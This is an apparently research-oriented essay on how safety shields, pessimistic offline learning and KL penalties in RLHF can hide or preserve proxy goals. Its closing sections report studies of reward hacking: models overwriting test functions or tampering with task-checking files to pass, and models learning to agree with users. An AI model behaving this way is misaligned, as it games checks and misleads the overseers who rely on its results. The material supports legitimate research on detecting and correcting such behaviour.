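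The shield's lookahead and update frequency also changed what the agents learned. In Gravity, when the shield looked 6 steps ahead, the agent earned a reward of 24.61 and 47.1% of its episodes were unsafe. At 200 steps, the agent's reward fell to 1.24 and only 1.5% of episodes were unsafe. In Crossroads, agents took the risky road whenever the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, and always took the safe one at 100 or more. Updating the shield every 2,000 episodes instead of every 250 improved results in Gravity but worsened them in Sinkholes.

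In the test most relevant to goal correction, Brorholt and colleagues restricted the agents' random actions to those the shield permitted. By default, agents could choose random actions from the full set, including ones the shield would have blocked. Under the restriction, the agents eventually stopped trying anything new once they had found a route that the shield allowed. In some environments that first route was good enough, and the restriction made no significant difference to reward. In Antlion and Gravity, it kept the agents from discovering better routes.

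A little exploration outside the shield may therefore be worth the risk, but in the corridor its value depends on where the shield acts. With four actions and a 5% exploration rate, the agent takes a particular random step in 1 of 80 attempts. If the shield guards only the entrance and the agent keeps going inwards after passing it, the agent reaches a side-passage coin about once in 2,700 training levels. If the coin is five steps in and the shield blocks each step, the agent must take five particular random steps in a row, which happens about once in 109 billion levels.

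Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it gradually. They also suggest directing exploration toward states and actions with little data, instead of choosing exploratory actions at random. They have not yet tested either improvement.

In all of these experiments, the agents didn't know how their environment behaved. Their reward was correct, and nobody tested whether they had learned a proxy goal. The agents in Antlion and Gravity missed a better route because the shield kept them from trying it. A shield could also keep an agent with a proxy goal from finding evidence against that goal, but this is an inference from the results, and Brorholt and colleagues didn't measure it.

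### Why a blocked proxy shows no regret

Suppose that a shield blocks every side passage in the corridor throughout training. In 97 of 100 levels the coin is at the end, and an agent that runs there earns 1, the maximum return. In the other 3, no permitted policy can reach the coin, so the end-seeking agent's return of 0 is also the best possible. The agent is therefore optimal among the permitted policies, with zero regret in every level. Without the shield, its regret would be 0.99 in each of those 3 levels.

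The shield also removes the training signal for turning in. It cuts the average reward for doing so from 0.99 to 0, so even an agent that tries to enter every time gets no reinforcement for it. The 97 ordinary levels may still teach the agent not to turn aside, and no reward counteracts this.

A search for high-regret levels would not find the fault. The max-latest estimate of regret is 0 because the shield has always kept the agent from reaching the coin. The oracle-latest estimate is also 0 if the program that computes the best return takes the shield into account.

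If the program ignores the shield, the estimate is close to 1, and the level-choosing program would keep sending the agent to passages that it can't enter, whatever its goal. The agent would learn as little from these levels as agents did from the unsolvable mazes in the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

An agent that really wants the coin does no better than the end-seeking agent until somebody removes the block:

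| Policy | Coins per 100 training levels, passages blocked | Coins per 100 deployment levels, passages still blocked | Coins per 100 deployment levels, block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the end | 97 | 50 | 50 |
| Go to the coin | 97 | 50 | 100 |

Designers who keep the shield on after training would see no difference between the two agents and would lose half of the coins with either. If they then notice the fence and switch the shield off, they might expect to get the missing coins. But the end-seeking agent would behave as before, because the shield was hiding its wrong goal as well as restraining it.

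The derivation holds only if the shield blocks every situation that could reveal the wrong goal, which requires all of them to be too dangerous or too unfamiliar to permit. Suppose that one of the 3 side passages has a low step instead of a drop, with a 0.1% risk of falling, and that the shield blocks anything above 0.5%. The agent can then enter that passage, and a coin there is as clear evidence against "go to the end" as a coin beside the drop.

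### When safe exploration costs almost nothing extra

A theorem in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) seems to contradict much of this pessimism. The paper studies an agent that explores without any reward, then receives a reward function and has to compute a nearly optimal policy from the data it already has. Because that reward could be anything, the agent needs to learn about the whole environment, including the parts that its present goal would never take it to. The paper proves that the agent can do this with a high probability of never violating a cost limit, and that it needs hardly any more data than it would without the limit.

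The agent knows the cost function and must keep the expected cost of each episode under a limit. It starts by following a baseline policy that is known to meet this limit with some margin. Once its model is accurate enough, it considers other policies and adds the model's possible error to each one's estimated cost. Of the policies that are still under the limit, it runs the one for which the model's predictions are most uncertain. It stops exploring when even the predictions for that policy are fairly certain.

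The proof by Huang and colleagues also limits how wrong the model can be about policies that break the cost limit. An agent can follow such a policy with a small probability and the baseline otherwise. The expected cost of this mixture changes in direct proportion to the forbidden policy's share, so a small enough share keeps it within the limit. Huang and colleagues construct their measure of uncertainty to be concave, which means that the mixture is at least as uncertain as a weighted average of the two policies. If the model is accurate for all the permitted mixtures, it therefore can't be very wrong about the forbidden policy.

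In the corridor, with a limit of 0.0001 falls per level and "go to the end" as the baseline, a policy that goes for every coin exceeds the limit because it averages 0.0003 falls per level. If the agent follows that policy one third of the time and the baseline otherwise, the average drops to exactly 0.0001. The agent can still collect the same evidence about side passages as it would without a limit, but it needs three times as many levels.

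How little this costs in general depends on the margins. For an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the number of episodes needed grows at most in proportion to

(HS²A / Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

where ε is the shortfall in return that the designers will accept. Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost any policy can achieve, and κ is the gap between the limit and the cost of the baseline. This formula is for the case where no limit applies to the final policy. With no limit during exploration either, the figure is HS²A/ε². "Nearly no additional" data therefore means that Huang and colleagues treat the margins as constants. A Δ of 0.1 multiplies the bound by 100, and the corridor's Δ of 0.0001 multiplies it by 100 million. The bound is a ceiling, and the corridor needs nowhere near that much, but in a larger environment with tight limits designers couldn't rely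 on the extra cost being small.

The theorem covers cost limits that allow some harm. In the corridor, it applies when the fence is up but the agent has not discovered it yet, and when the drop is open but the designers accept an occasional fall. It does not apply if the limit is zero, because then there is no margin. It also does not apply to a shield that blocks the side passage in every episode, because no mixture can include an action the agent can never take.

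The accepted shortfall must also be small, because any shortfall confined to side-passage coins is still about 17 times larger in deployment than in training.

The other important assumption is that the reward arrives after exploration, as a correct function that covers every state and action. An agent with that function and an accurate model can work out that the coin in the side passage is worth fetching. The CoinRun agent had to generalise from only the rewards it happened to receive. Safe reward-free exploration could still give such an agent the missing experience, because it would take the agent into side passages for reasons unrelated to its goal. If designers then attached the correct rewards to the recorded trips, the data would contradict the proxy "go to the end". But a neural network could still learn that proxy if those trips were a small enough share of its training.

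## Conservative offline learning and wrong rewards

In offline learning, the agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset and doesn't act until training is over. It can't cause an accident while it learns, which makes the method attractive for driving, medicine and robotics. But any evidence against a proxy goal has to be in the dataset, and the usual offline methods also steer the trained policy away from anything the data don't cover.

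### Why offline learners need pessimism

Q-learning values an action by adding its reward to the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Suppose the next state offers four actions, each with a true value of 0.5, and the dataset contains only one of them. The network's values for the other three are guesses. If the highest guess is 0.8, the maximum is 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the error spreads back to earlier states. An online agent would soon try the action, receive 0.5 and lower its estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a network trained offline gets no such correction. If the corridor data contains no step off the edge of the drop, the network could give that step a higher value than the coin.

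The standard remedy is pessimism, which assigns low value to whatever the data do not cover. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts pessimism with the usual online strategy, in which agents overrate uncertain actions so that they will try them. A pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high.

One version, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the data accumulate:

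Q̃(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − β / √n(s, a)

Q̂ is the ordinary estimate, n is how many times the data show the action being taken in that state, and β sets how pessimistic the estimate is. An action that never appears in the data for that state gets the lowest possible value.

Take a dataset of 10,000 corridor levels, 300 of them with a coin in a side passage, and set β = 3. If every recorded trip into a passage reached the coin, Q̂ is 1 for entering and 0 for running on. The policy then depends on how many trips there are:

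| Recorded trips into a passage with a coin | Pessimistic value of entering | Pessimistic value of running on | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest possible | −0.17 | Runs on |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.17 | Runs on |
| 25 | 0.40 | −0.18 | Enters |

With four trips, all the evidence favours entering, but the agent still runs on. It needs seven trips before the evidence outweighs the penalty.

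Conservative Q-learning (CQL) works without counts. It adds a term to the training loss:

α × (log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data))

The sum runs over all actions, a_data is the action in the data, and α sets the strength. Training therefore lowers high estimates in general and raises those of recorded actions. Suppose running on is the only action in the data, and Q is 1 for entering and 0 for running on. The bracket then equals 1.31. Lowering the estimate for entering to −3 reduces the bracket to 0.05, although the data contain no evidence that entering is bad.

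Other methods penalise the policy directly for departing from the behaviour that produced the data, much as developers keep a language model close to a reference model.

### A proxy goal learned offline

Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether a conservative learner picks up a proxy goal. They trained CQL agents on a maze dataset with 6,000 episodes in which the goal was at the top right and 200 in which it was placed at random. The random episodes made up about 3% of the data, close to the share of side-passage coins in the corridor example.

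With ordinary uniform sampling, the agents reached the top right reliably but did worse when the goal was elsewhere. The weaker agents still reached the top-right corner of hard mazes, so they could navigate well and were wrong only about where the goal was. Their score on the usual mazes levelled off after 10,000 to 20,000 training steps. Developers who evaluated them on mazes like those in the data would probably have stopped training at that point and missed the fault.

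Gupta and colleagues then trained several copies of the value network and had the agents train more often on records where the copies disagreed. These agents took half as many training steps to match the best random-goal score of agents that sampled records uniformly, though both ended at similar scores. In a car-racing game, agents that sampled this way from 70% of the data beat agents that sampled uniformly from all of it.

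The choice of records can therefore speed up correction without new exploration, provided the contradicting records exist. The experiment doesn't show that pessimism caused the proxy, because Gupta and colleagues did not compare CQL with a learner that had no pessimism.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also make an agent behave well when its reward is badly wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in existing datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms: ATAC, PSPI, implicit Q-learning (IQL), CQL and the decision transformer. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic.

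Half of the 30 datasets came from D4RL, a standard benchmark, and involved three simulated robots that have to move forward quickly. The hopper has one leg and the walker has two, and an episode ends if either falls. The half-cheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. These are some of the results for ATAC, averaged over 10 training runs:

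| Robot and source of the data | Score of the data | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, one mediocre policy | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, one expert policy | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
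| Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert policies | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, training on any of the three wrong rewards scored higher than training on the true one. The true reward includes a bonus for staying upright, so the negated reward penalises the hopper for every step it survives. Yet the hopper trained on the negated reward stayed up for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the data. Imitation can't explain this, because a policy that copied the data scored only 53.3.

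The other datasets came from Meta-World, in which a robot arm performs tasks such as opening a drawer. In the peg-insertion task, a policy trained to copy the data succeeded 58% of the time on new goal positions. ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, and between 83% and 92% with the wrong ones.

Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls from the hopper and walker data before training with wrong rewards, because otherwise an agent could stay within the data by falling. The removal itself changed some scores, which complicates the comparison between true and wrong rewards. On hopper data from an untrained policy, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 18.4 to 30.5 with wrong ones, but it scored 18.8 with the true reward once the falls were removed. On the walker's mediocre data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 1.2 to 14.5 with wrong ones. It scored only 2.1 with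 the true reward once the falls were removed, so its lower scores with wrong rewards are not clear evidence that it is sensitive to the reward.

They also tuned the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, using the true score. Designers who had only a wrong reward could not do that, so they might get worse results.

### The key and the lava

In a small grid world, an agent has 20 steps to reach a key. Reaching the key gives a reward of 1, touching lava gives −1, and every other step gives −0.01. The dataset has 100 identical episodes that take the best route to the key and 400 identical episodes that end in the lava. An agent that copies the most common behaviour walks into the lava and averages −1.19. PEVI earned 0.92, the best possible return, with the true reward and with all three wrong ones.

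The lava episodes stop early, so the data contain no actions after the agent touches the lava. PEVI therefore assigns the lowest possible value to what follows. The successful agent stays with the key until the 20 steps are over, so the data cover its whole route.

Suppose that β = 1, all rewards are zero and the agent touches the lava on its fifth step. Each action on the key route occurs at least 100 times, so the penalty is at most 0.1 per step, or 2 for the whole route. In Li and colleagues' implementation, the value after the lava would be −16. If the rewards are negated instead, the lava is worth +1 and the key −1, but this change is too small to make up the difference.

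Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct", although the algorithm has no separate goal of surviving. The tendency produces good behaviour here because people stopped the bad episodes early. Engineers often do this with real robots too, for instance by resetting one that is about to fall or is making no progress.

### Pessimism as a constraint

The main theorem generalises from the grid world. The data support is the set of state-action pairs that occur in the data with positive probability. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

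maximise J_label(π) subject to J_out(π) ≤ 0

where J_label is the expected return under the reward labels in the data, right or wrong, and J_out is the expected discounted number of steps outside the data support. This is a constrained Markov decision process with a cost limit of zero, except that the cost is leaving the data.

The proof covers every reward function that agrees with the labels inside the data and differs from them outside it. A pessimistic algorithm has to do nearly as well as possible under all of these functions, including one that gives a huge penalty for each step outside the data. A policy that often left the data would do badly under that function.

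The paper calls the second ingredient positive data bias. Roughly, a dataset has it to degree 1/ε if, for every reward labelling under consideration, any policy that solves the constrained problem comes within ε of the best true return. With enough pessimism and data, the learned policy then also comes within about ε of the best, and it rarely leaves the data. Data from an optimal policy meet the condition with ε = 0, because a policy can stay within them only by behaving optimally.

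Offline learning can therefore succeed if the reward is correct and the data cover good behaviour, or if the data are so well chosen that the reward hardly matters. The theorem doesn't account for the difficulty of finding the right policy in practice, and that difficulty may partly explain why some algorithms did much worse than others.

In the corridor, suppose the agent that produced the data always ran to the end. Running to the end is then the only policy within the data support, so ε equals that policy's training regret, about 0.03, whatever the reward labels are. The guarantee covers only levels drawn in the same proportions as in training, so it does not extend to deployment.

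### What a wrong goal can hide behind

These results suggest that a wrong goal may do little harm while the agent stays within well-chosen data. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from a safety benchmark by deleting every record with a safety cost and running ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. One of these, ATAC, stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16, compared with 7 for the best specialised safe method on each task. But on four circling tasks, its cost was about three to six times the limit.

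Deleting unsafe records can also delete evidence about the goal. If designers remove every trip beside the open drop, the corridor data no longer contain any coins in side passages, and the agent learns to run to the end regardless of the reward labels. A shield that blocks every passage has the same effect on the agent's goal.

Good performance is also weak evidence that an agent has learned the right goal. In the grid world, agents trained to seek the key and agents trained to seek the lava took the same route. Li and colleagues changed the reward labels but didn't measure what the agents had learned to pursue, so extending their results from wrong labels to proxy goals is an inference. But if staying within the data support leaves an agent only one course of action, its behaviour there can't show whether it has a proxy goal or the intended one.

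Wider data coverage makes a correct reward more useful but a wrong one more dangerous. With the true reward, ATAC's score rose from 84.8 on hopper data from one mediocre policy to 101.5 on data from many policies. With the negated reward, it fell from 91.5 to 48.1. The many policies gave ATAC more ways to stay within the data, and a wrong reward could favour bad ones. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found something similar in factory scheduling, where broad random data helped only if the reward was frequent and matched the real objective.

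Li and colleagues also warn that when the bias in the data runs against what the user wants, offline learning fails even with the right reward. For example, an agent may reproduce racial or gender bias in its data, and changing the reward labels may not easily correct it. Adding more labels would not necessarily help either. In the analysis of *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), the pessimism penalty depends on which states and actions the dataset contains, regardless of which have reward labels. If the corridor data contain no trips into side passages, the agent will still run to the end even if every record is labelled correctly.

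### Testing with wrong rewards

Li and colleagues propose that researchers test offline algorithms with wrong rewards as well as the true one. They summarise the result in a score:

estimated positive bias = J* / max(J* − J_worst, 0)

J* is an estimate of the best return, and J_worst is the lowest true return among the agents trained with zero, random and negated rewards. If J* is 100, the hopper data from one mediocre policy score about 12 with ATAC, and the half-cheetah data from mediocre and expert policies score 1.7. A high score means an agent can do well on the dataset without learning anything from the reward.

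In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) had independently found that many algorithms did surprisingly well on D4RL with zero or constant rewards. In Maze2D, where the data show an agent travelling to many random goals, these rewards made performance much worse. Some researchers now check for this effect. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), for example, reports a zero-reward score beside the true-reward score.

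Zero, random and negated rewards are crude substitutes for a proxy goal. On varied CoinRun data, a negated reward would probably produce very different behaviour from the true one, while a reward for going right might not. Designers could test whether the data can separate the true goal from a particular proxy by relabelling the data with that proxy and comparing the resulting policies, but they would have to think of the proxy first. In the corridor dataset with four recorded trips, an agent rewarded for reaching the end behaves the same as one rewarded for coins, while with 25 trips, only the agent rewarded for coins enters.

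### When fine-tuning begins

Developers often train a policy offline and then let it improve through its own experience, which is called offline-to-online fine-tuning. The agent can then reach situations outside the dataset, so a fault that the data concealed can start to matter. If the reward is still wrong, as it was for the hopper that lost points for staying upright, the agent may learn from new experience to collect that reward by falling. Fine-tuning with a correct reward could instead fix a proxy goal, provided that the agent reaches situations where the goal and the reward conflict.

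Even when the rewards are correct, studies find that performance can drop early in fine-tuning. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), fine-tuning with IQL made the policy worse in most of the simulated robot tasks. In a longer run with the hopper, performance dropped sharply, recovered, and ended above its starting level after a million steps. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports faster recovery with a newer method. Across 24 runs, the policy took a median of 12,000 steps to regain its starting performance, and the slowest run took 38,000.

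A drop of this kind isn't a reliable sign of a wrong goal. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces fine-tuning failures to diverging value estimates and growing errors on the original data. None of these studies tested for a proxy goal, so a recovered score doesn't show that the goal is right either.

Pessimism can also persist after offline training. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a critic carried over from offline training kept its estimates too low during fine-tuning, while a newly initialised critic became accurate faster. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) concludes that the agent has to learn the values it needs from online interaction. The corridor agent would have little reason to enter side passages that its critic undervalues, even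 after the fence is up.

The PEVI agent with four recorded trips needs three more before it prefers to enter. If 10% of its actions are chosen at random from four options, and one accidental turn is enough to take it to the coin, it would need about 4,000 training levels or about 240 deployment levels to make those three trips.

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off* suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback during early fine-tuning, or delaying large updates. Either would limit the damage from an early drop in performance. But in the corridor, the fallback policy runs to the end. If it takes over whenever the agent leaves familiar states, it also prevents the three trips that would correct the goal.

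## Language models kept close to a reference model

Language models go through a similar sequence of offline training and fine-tuning. A developer first trains the model to imitate existing text, then improves it with reinforcement learning on the model's own responses. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty is a softer form of pessimism, since it discourages unfamiliar outputs without ruling them out.

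In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the prompt is the starting state, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the episode ends when the response is finished. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the reward model as the language model's environment because it supplies the reward for further training. In the usual model of human preferences, if one response scores one point higher than another, people choose it about 73% of the time.

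### The penalty and rare outputs

The reference model is usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning began. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, write the penalised objective as

maximise the average of r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where y is a response, r(y) is its reward, π(y) and π_ref(y) are its probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy makes a response ten times as likely as the reference model does, that response costs 2.3β. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

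The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose that one output has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, and that all other outputs have a reward of 0:

| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Best probability for the rare output | Penalised score of the best policy |
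|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7 in a million | 0.000003 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | 0.31 |

A policy identical to the reference model would score almost exactly 0, so at β = 0.1, finding the only rewarded output improves the score by just 0.002. A strong penalty makes the discovery nearly worthless under the training objective, much as a shield removes the regret of a policy that never enters a side passage.

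These are the probabilities that training would reach if it knew the reward of every output. In practice, the model has to produce an output before it can be scored, and the reference model produces this one about once in a million samples. A run that sampled 50,000 responses from the reference model would have a 5% chance of including the output at least once. Lowering β raises the probability that training could eventually reach, but it doesn't make the model more likely to produce the output for the first time.

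In the corridor example, if the reference policy enters a side passage with a coin 0.1% of the time and entering is worth 0.99, the best penalised policy enters 95% of the time at β = 0.1 and 0.7% of the time at β = 0.5. If the reference policy never enters, the best penalised policy never enters either, for any β.

### Errors that the penalty contains and conceals

The penalty protects against a reward model that is wrong about unusual responses. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier work in which language models trained to maximise a learned reward first improved by the true standard and then got worse. The decline was gentler with larger reward models and more training data.

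Their own experiments used small environments with one true reward and a series of imperfect ones. They gradually weakened the regularisation, which keeps the policy from fully maximising its reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell at some point as they optimised the policy harder for the imperfect reward. One of their two kinds of regularisation gave a bonus for random behaviour, which is mathematically the same as penalising departures from a uniformly random reference policy. Early in training, changes that raise one reward tend to raise the other. Once those changes run out, the remaining ways to raise the imperfect reward may lower the true one.

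Now suppose the one-in-a-million output is a bad answer that the reward model wrongly scores 1. The table still applies, because the formula uses the reward model's score, not the answer's true quality. At β = 0.5 the policy gives the bad answer 7 times in a million, so the error does little harm.

However, raters will rarely see the bad answer. If they check 10,000 responses from the best policy at β = 0.1, they will see it about 200 times and can correct the reward model. At β = 0.5, they have a 7% chance of seeing it even once. If they miss it, the error stays in the reward model and can do damage later if someone lowers β or uses the same reward model to train a language model that gives such answers more often.

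Developers may not have to restrict responses so broadly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the KL penalty only to the model's predictions of the words in the prompt, not to its response. On three tasks where ordinary training led models to exploit flaws in the reward up to 100% of the time, this kept the rate under 3%, with equal or better accuracy. The conventional penalty may also make models' written reasoning a less faithful account of what they did, as *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* mentions, citing work from the UK's AI Security Institute.

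### A wrong reward model and a wrong goal

Papers on language models often call the reward model a "proxy". *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), for instance, distinguishes the proxy reward used in training from the ground-truth reward it stands in for. A flaw in that proxy is an error in the reward, but a policy can learn a proxy goal even from a perfect reward model.

When a language model is rewarded for correct answers, the reward model may overrate confident wrong ones. More ratings of such answers can correct the reward model. A different problem can arise when every score is right but every opinion that users state in the training prompts happens to be correct. The language model can then earn full reward by agreeing with the user. More ratings on the same prompts will not correct this, because agreeing is the right response to all of them, so developers need prompts in which the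 user is mistaken.

When training includes prompts from mistaken users, the effect of the penalty depends on how often the reference model already contradicts them. If every contradiction earns a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, a reference model that contradicts these users 10% of the time leads to a best policy that does so nearly always. If the reference model contradicts them only once in a million responses, the best policy does so about 2% of the time. The penalty therefore helps preserve a proxy goal that the reference model already has, but does little to protect one that appears only during reinforcement learning.

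### Fresh ratings and fixed ones

Preference learning can be offline, using a fixed set of rated responses, or online, using new ratings of the current policy's responses. The best-known offline method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy without a separate reward model. It adjusts the policy so that, relative to the reference model, preferred responses become more likely than rejected ones.

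According to a theorem by Song and colleagues, described in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if their data cover the whole range of possible responses. Online methods such as PPO need only partial coverage for the same guarantee, because they can generate missing responses and receive scores for them.

The same paper describes a hybrid method that learns preferences from fixed data and samples fresh responses only to calculate the KL penalty. This sampling keeps the policy near the reference model more reliably, but nobody rates the fresh responses, so they cannot be used to find mistakes in the ratings.

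*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) adds a lower bound on the error of every purely offline method. The bound depends on how well the data cover the best policy or, if a different language model wrote the responses, on that model's coverage. Experiments also favor online learning, although *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which cites several such studies, says there are still good reasons to develop offline methods.

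Online learning has its own limit, since fresh ratings add little if the new responses resemble the old ones. Xie and colleagues call it passive exploration when a learner simply samples from its current policy. They prove that online DPO can then fail even in a problem with only two possible outputs. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which, with constant probability, every policy stays at least 1/8 below the best penalised score for

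½ × exp(1/(8β))

rounds. At β = 0.05 that is only 6 rounds, but at β = 0.01 it is about 134,000. The reference model in the proof gives the better output so little probability that the learner may never try it. The theorem does not cover β = 0.1, and in the million-to-one example no policy could fall that far short by missing the rare output, since the output is worth only 0.002 there.

Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to online DPO. In each round, the current policy writes one response, the reference model writes another, and a rater picks the better one. The bonus is an extra term in the training loss that makes responses like the reference model's less likely, which shifts probability towards responses the reference model seldom writes. If those responses are bad, training on the ratings makes them less likely again. Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain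 conditions on the problem, XPO finds a nearly optimal policy with a manageable number of ratings, however poorly the starting model covers the good responses. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched versions of DPO without the bonus while using significantly less preference data.

A bonus of this kind would show raters unusual outputs, which could help them find errors that the penalty had hidden. However, the proof assumes that the ratings follow the true reward, and raters may be least reliable on responses unlike any they have seen. The bonus also varies only the responses, not the prompts. If the users in the training prompts are never mistaken, a model that has learned to agree with users will keep that goal however widely it explores.

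### Beyond what the base model samples

A model would depend less on the reference model if it could easily develop behaviour absent from its starting policy. Many recent studies suggest that reinforcement learning mostly increases how often a model produces good answers it could already give. They compare how many problems a model solves on its first attempt with how many it solves at least once in many attempts.

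*What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical lessons from training, found that first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in factual recall. After reinforcement learning, models did as well in one or two attempts as they previously had in 16 or 32, but most of the advantage was gone at 256 attempts.

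Most of the gain from reinforcement learning can come from changes to a small share of tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's first-attempt score on 120 competition mathematics problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. The researchers then had the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. This combination recovered 90.5% of the gain. It also solved more problems within 256 attempts than the trained model did, so the rest of the training had apparently reduced the variety of solutions.

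*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that the reasoning in answers from models trained with reinforcement learning was already present in the base model's samples, and that the range of problems the models could solve often narrowed as training went on. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could add new reasoning patterns.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a version of this limit for a simplified language model. If the base model gives the correct response a reasonable probability q, the number of scored attempts needed grows roughly with 1/q. If the base model does hardly better than chance, that number can grow exponentially with the response's length.

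The limit weakens if the model gets a reward for each correct step, not just for the final answer. Suppose a response consists of 20 choices with two options each. Guessing the whole sequence takes about a million attempts, but if each choice earns its own reward, the model needs about two guesses per choice, or 40 in all. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found this kind of effect in practice. A small model produced the target behaviour about 0.5% of the time and did not learn it when only the finished result earned a reward. Rewards for partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%.

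The base model therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on what further training can achieve, and several of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. The experiments also measured ability rather than goals. They suggest that correcting a proxy goal will be slow if the base model almost never does what the intended goal requires. Step-by-step rewards could help, but only where developers already know which behaviour they want the model to find.

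### Removing loopholes or correcting their use

Reinforcement learning can also amplify rare behaviour that developers do not want, such as reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on programming problems where its code could overwrite the function that tested it. At first the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses, but it discovered the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps.

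Wong and colleagues compared closing the loophole with leaving it open and correcting the model, using a detector that recognised every hack:

| Training | Reward hacking in the final test |
|---|---|
| Loophole open, no correction | About 79% |
| Loophole closed | About 0% |
| Loophole open, penalty for each hack | About 0% |
| Loophole open, hacks dropped from training | 0.9% |

The flaw here is in the reward, but the comparison also bears on learned goals. When the loophole is closed, "pass the tests" and "solve the problem" call for the same code, so training does not distinguish between the two goals. When the loophole is open and hacks are penalised, the goals call for different code and the reward favours the intended one. The extra evidence from correction made no visible difference to hacking in this test, where the model trained without the loophole hardly ever used it. Both corrected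 models wrote better code than that model, but the researchers could not establish why.

Removing hacks from the training data worked slightly less well than penalising them because it did not discourage related behaviour. Some responses solved the problem correctly but also tried to overwrite the tests. These stayed in the training data and became more common, and actual hacks gradually increased too.

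Correction also depends on the detector. When Wong and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 90%, one run with penalties learned to hack, and the average hacking rate rose to 15%. A detector based on the model's internal activity was only 80% accurate during training, yet penalties based on it kept the hacking rate at 0%. Across all the imperfect detectors, the hacking rate exceeded 20% in four runs that dropped flagged responses and in one that penalised them. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found in toy environments that penalties and filtering removed detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones.

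Another option is to remove bad examples before reinforcement learning starts. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had models imitate 15,599 solutions to an arithmetic puzzle, of which about 1.2% cheated by tampering with the files that defined or checked the task. One model with 7 billion parameters had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it imitated these solutions first, it later cheated in over 96% of its final answers. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before imitation, cheating stayed near zero although the loophole was still open, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any method they tried. Penalties during reinforcement learning brought cheating below 20% and preserved the model's ability to solve puzzles.

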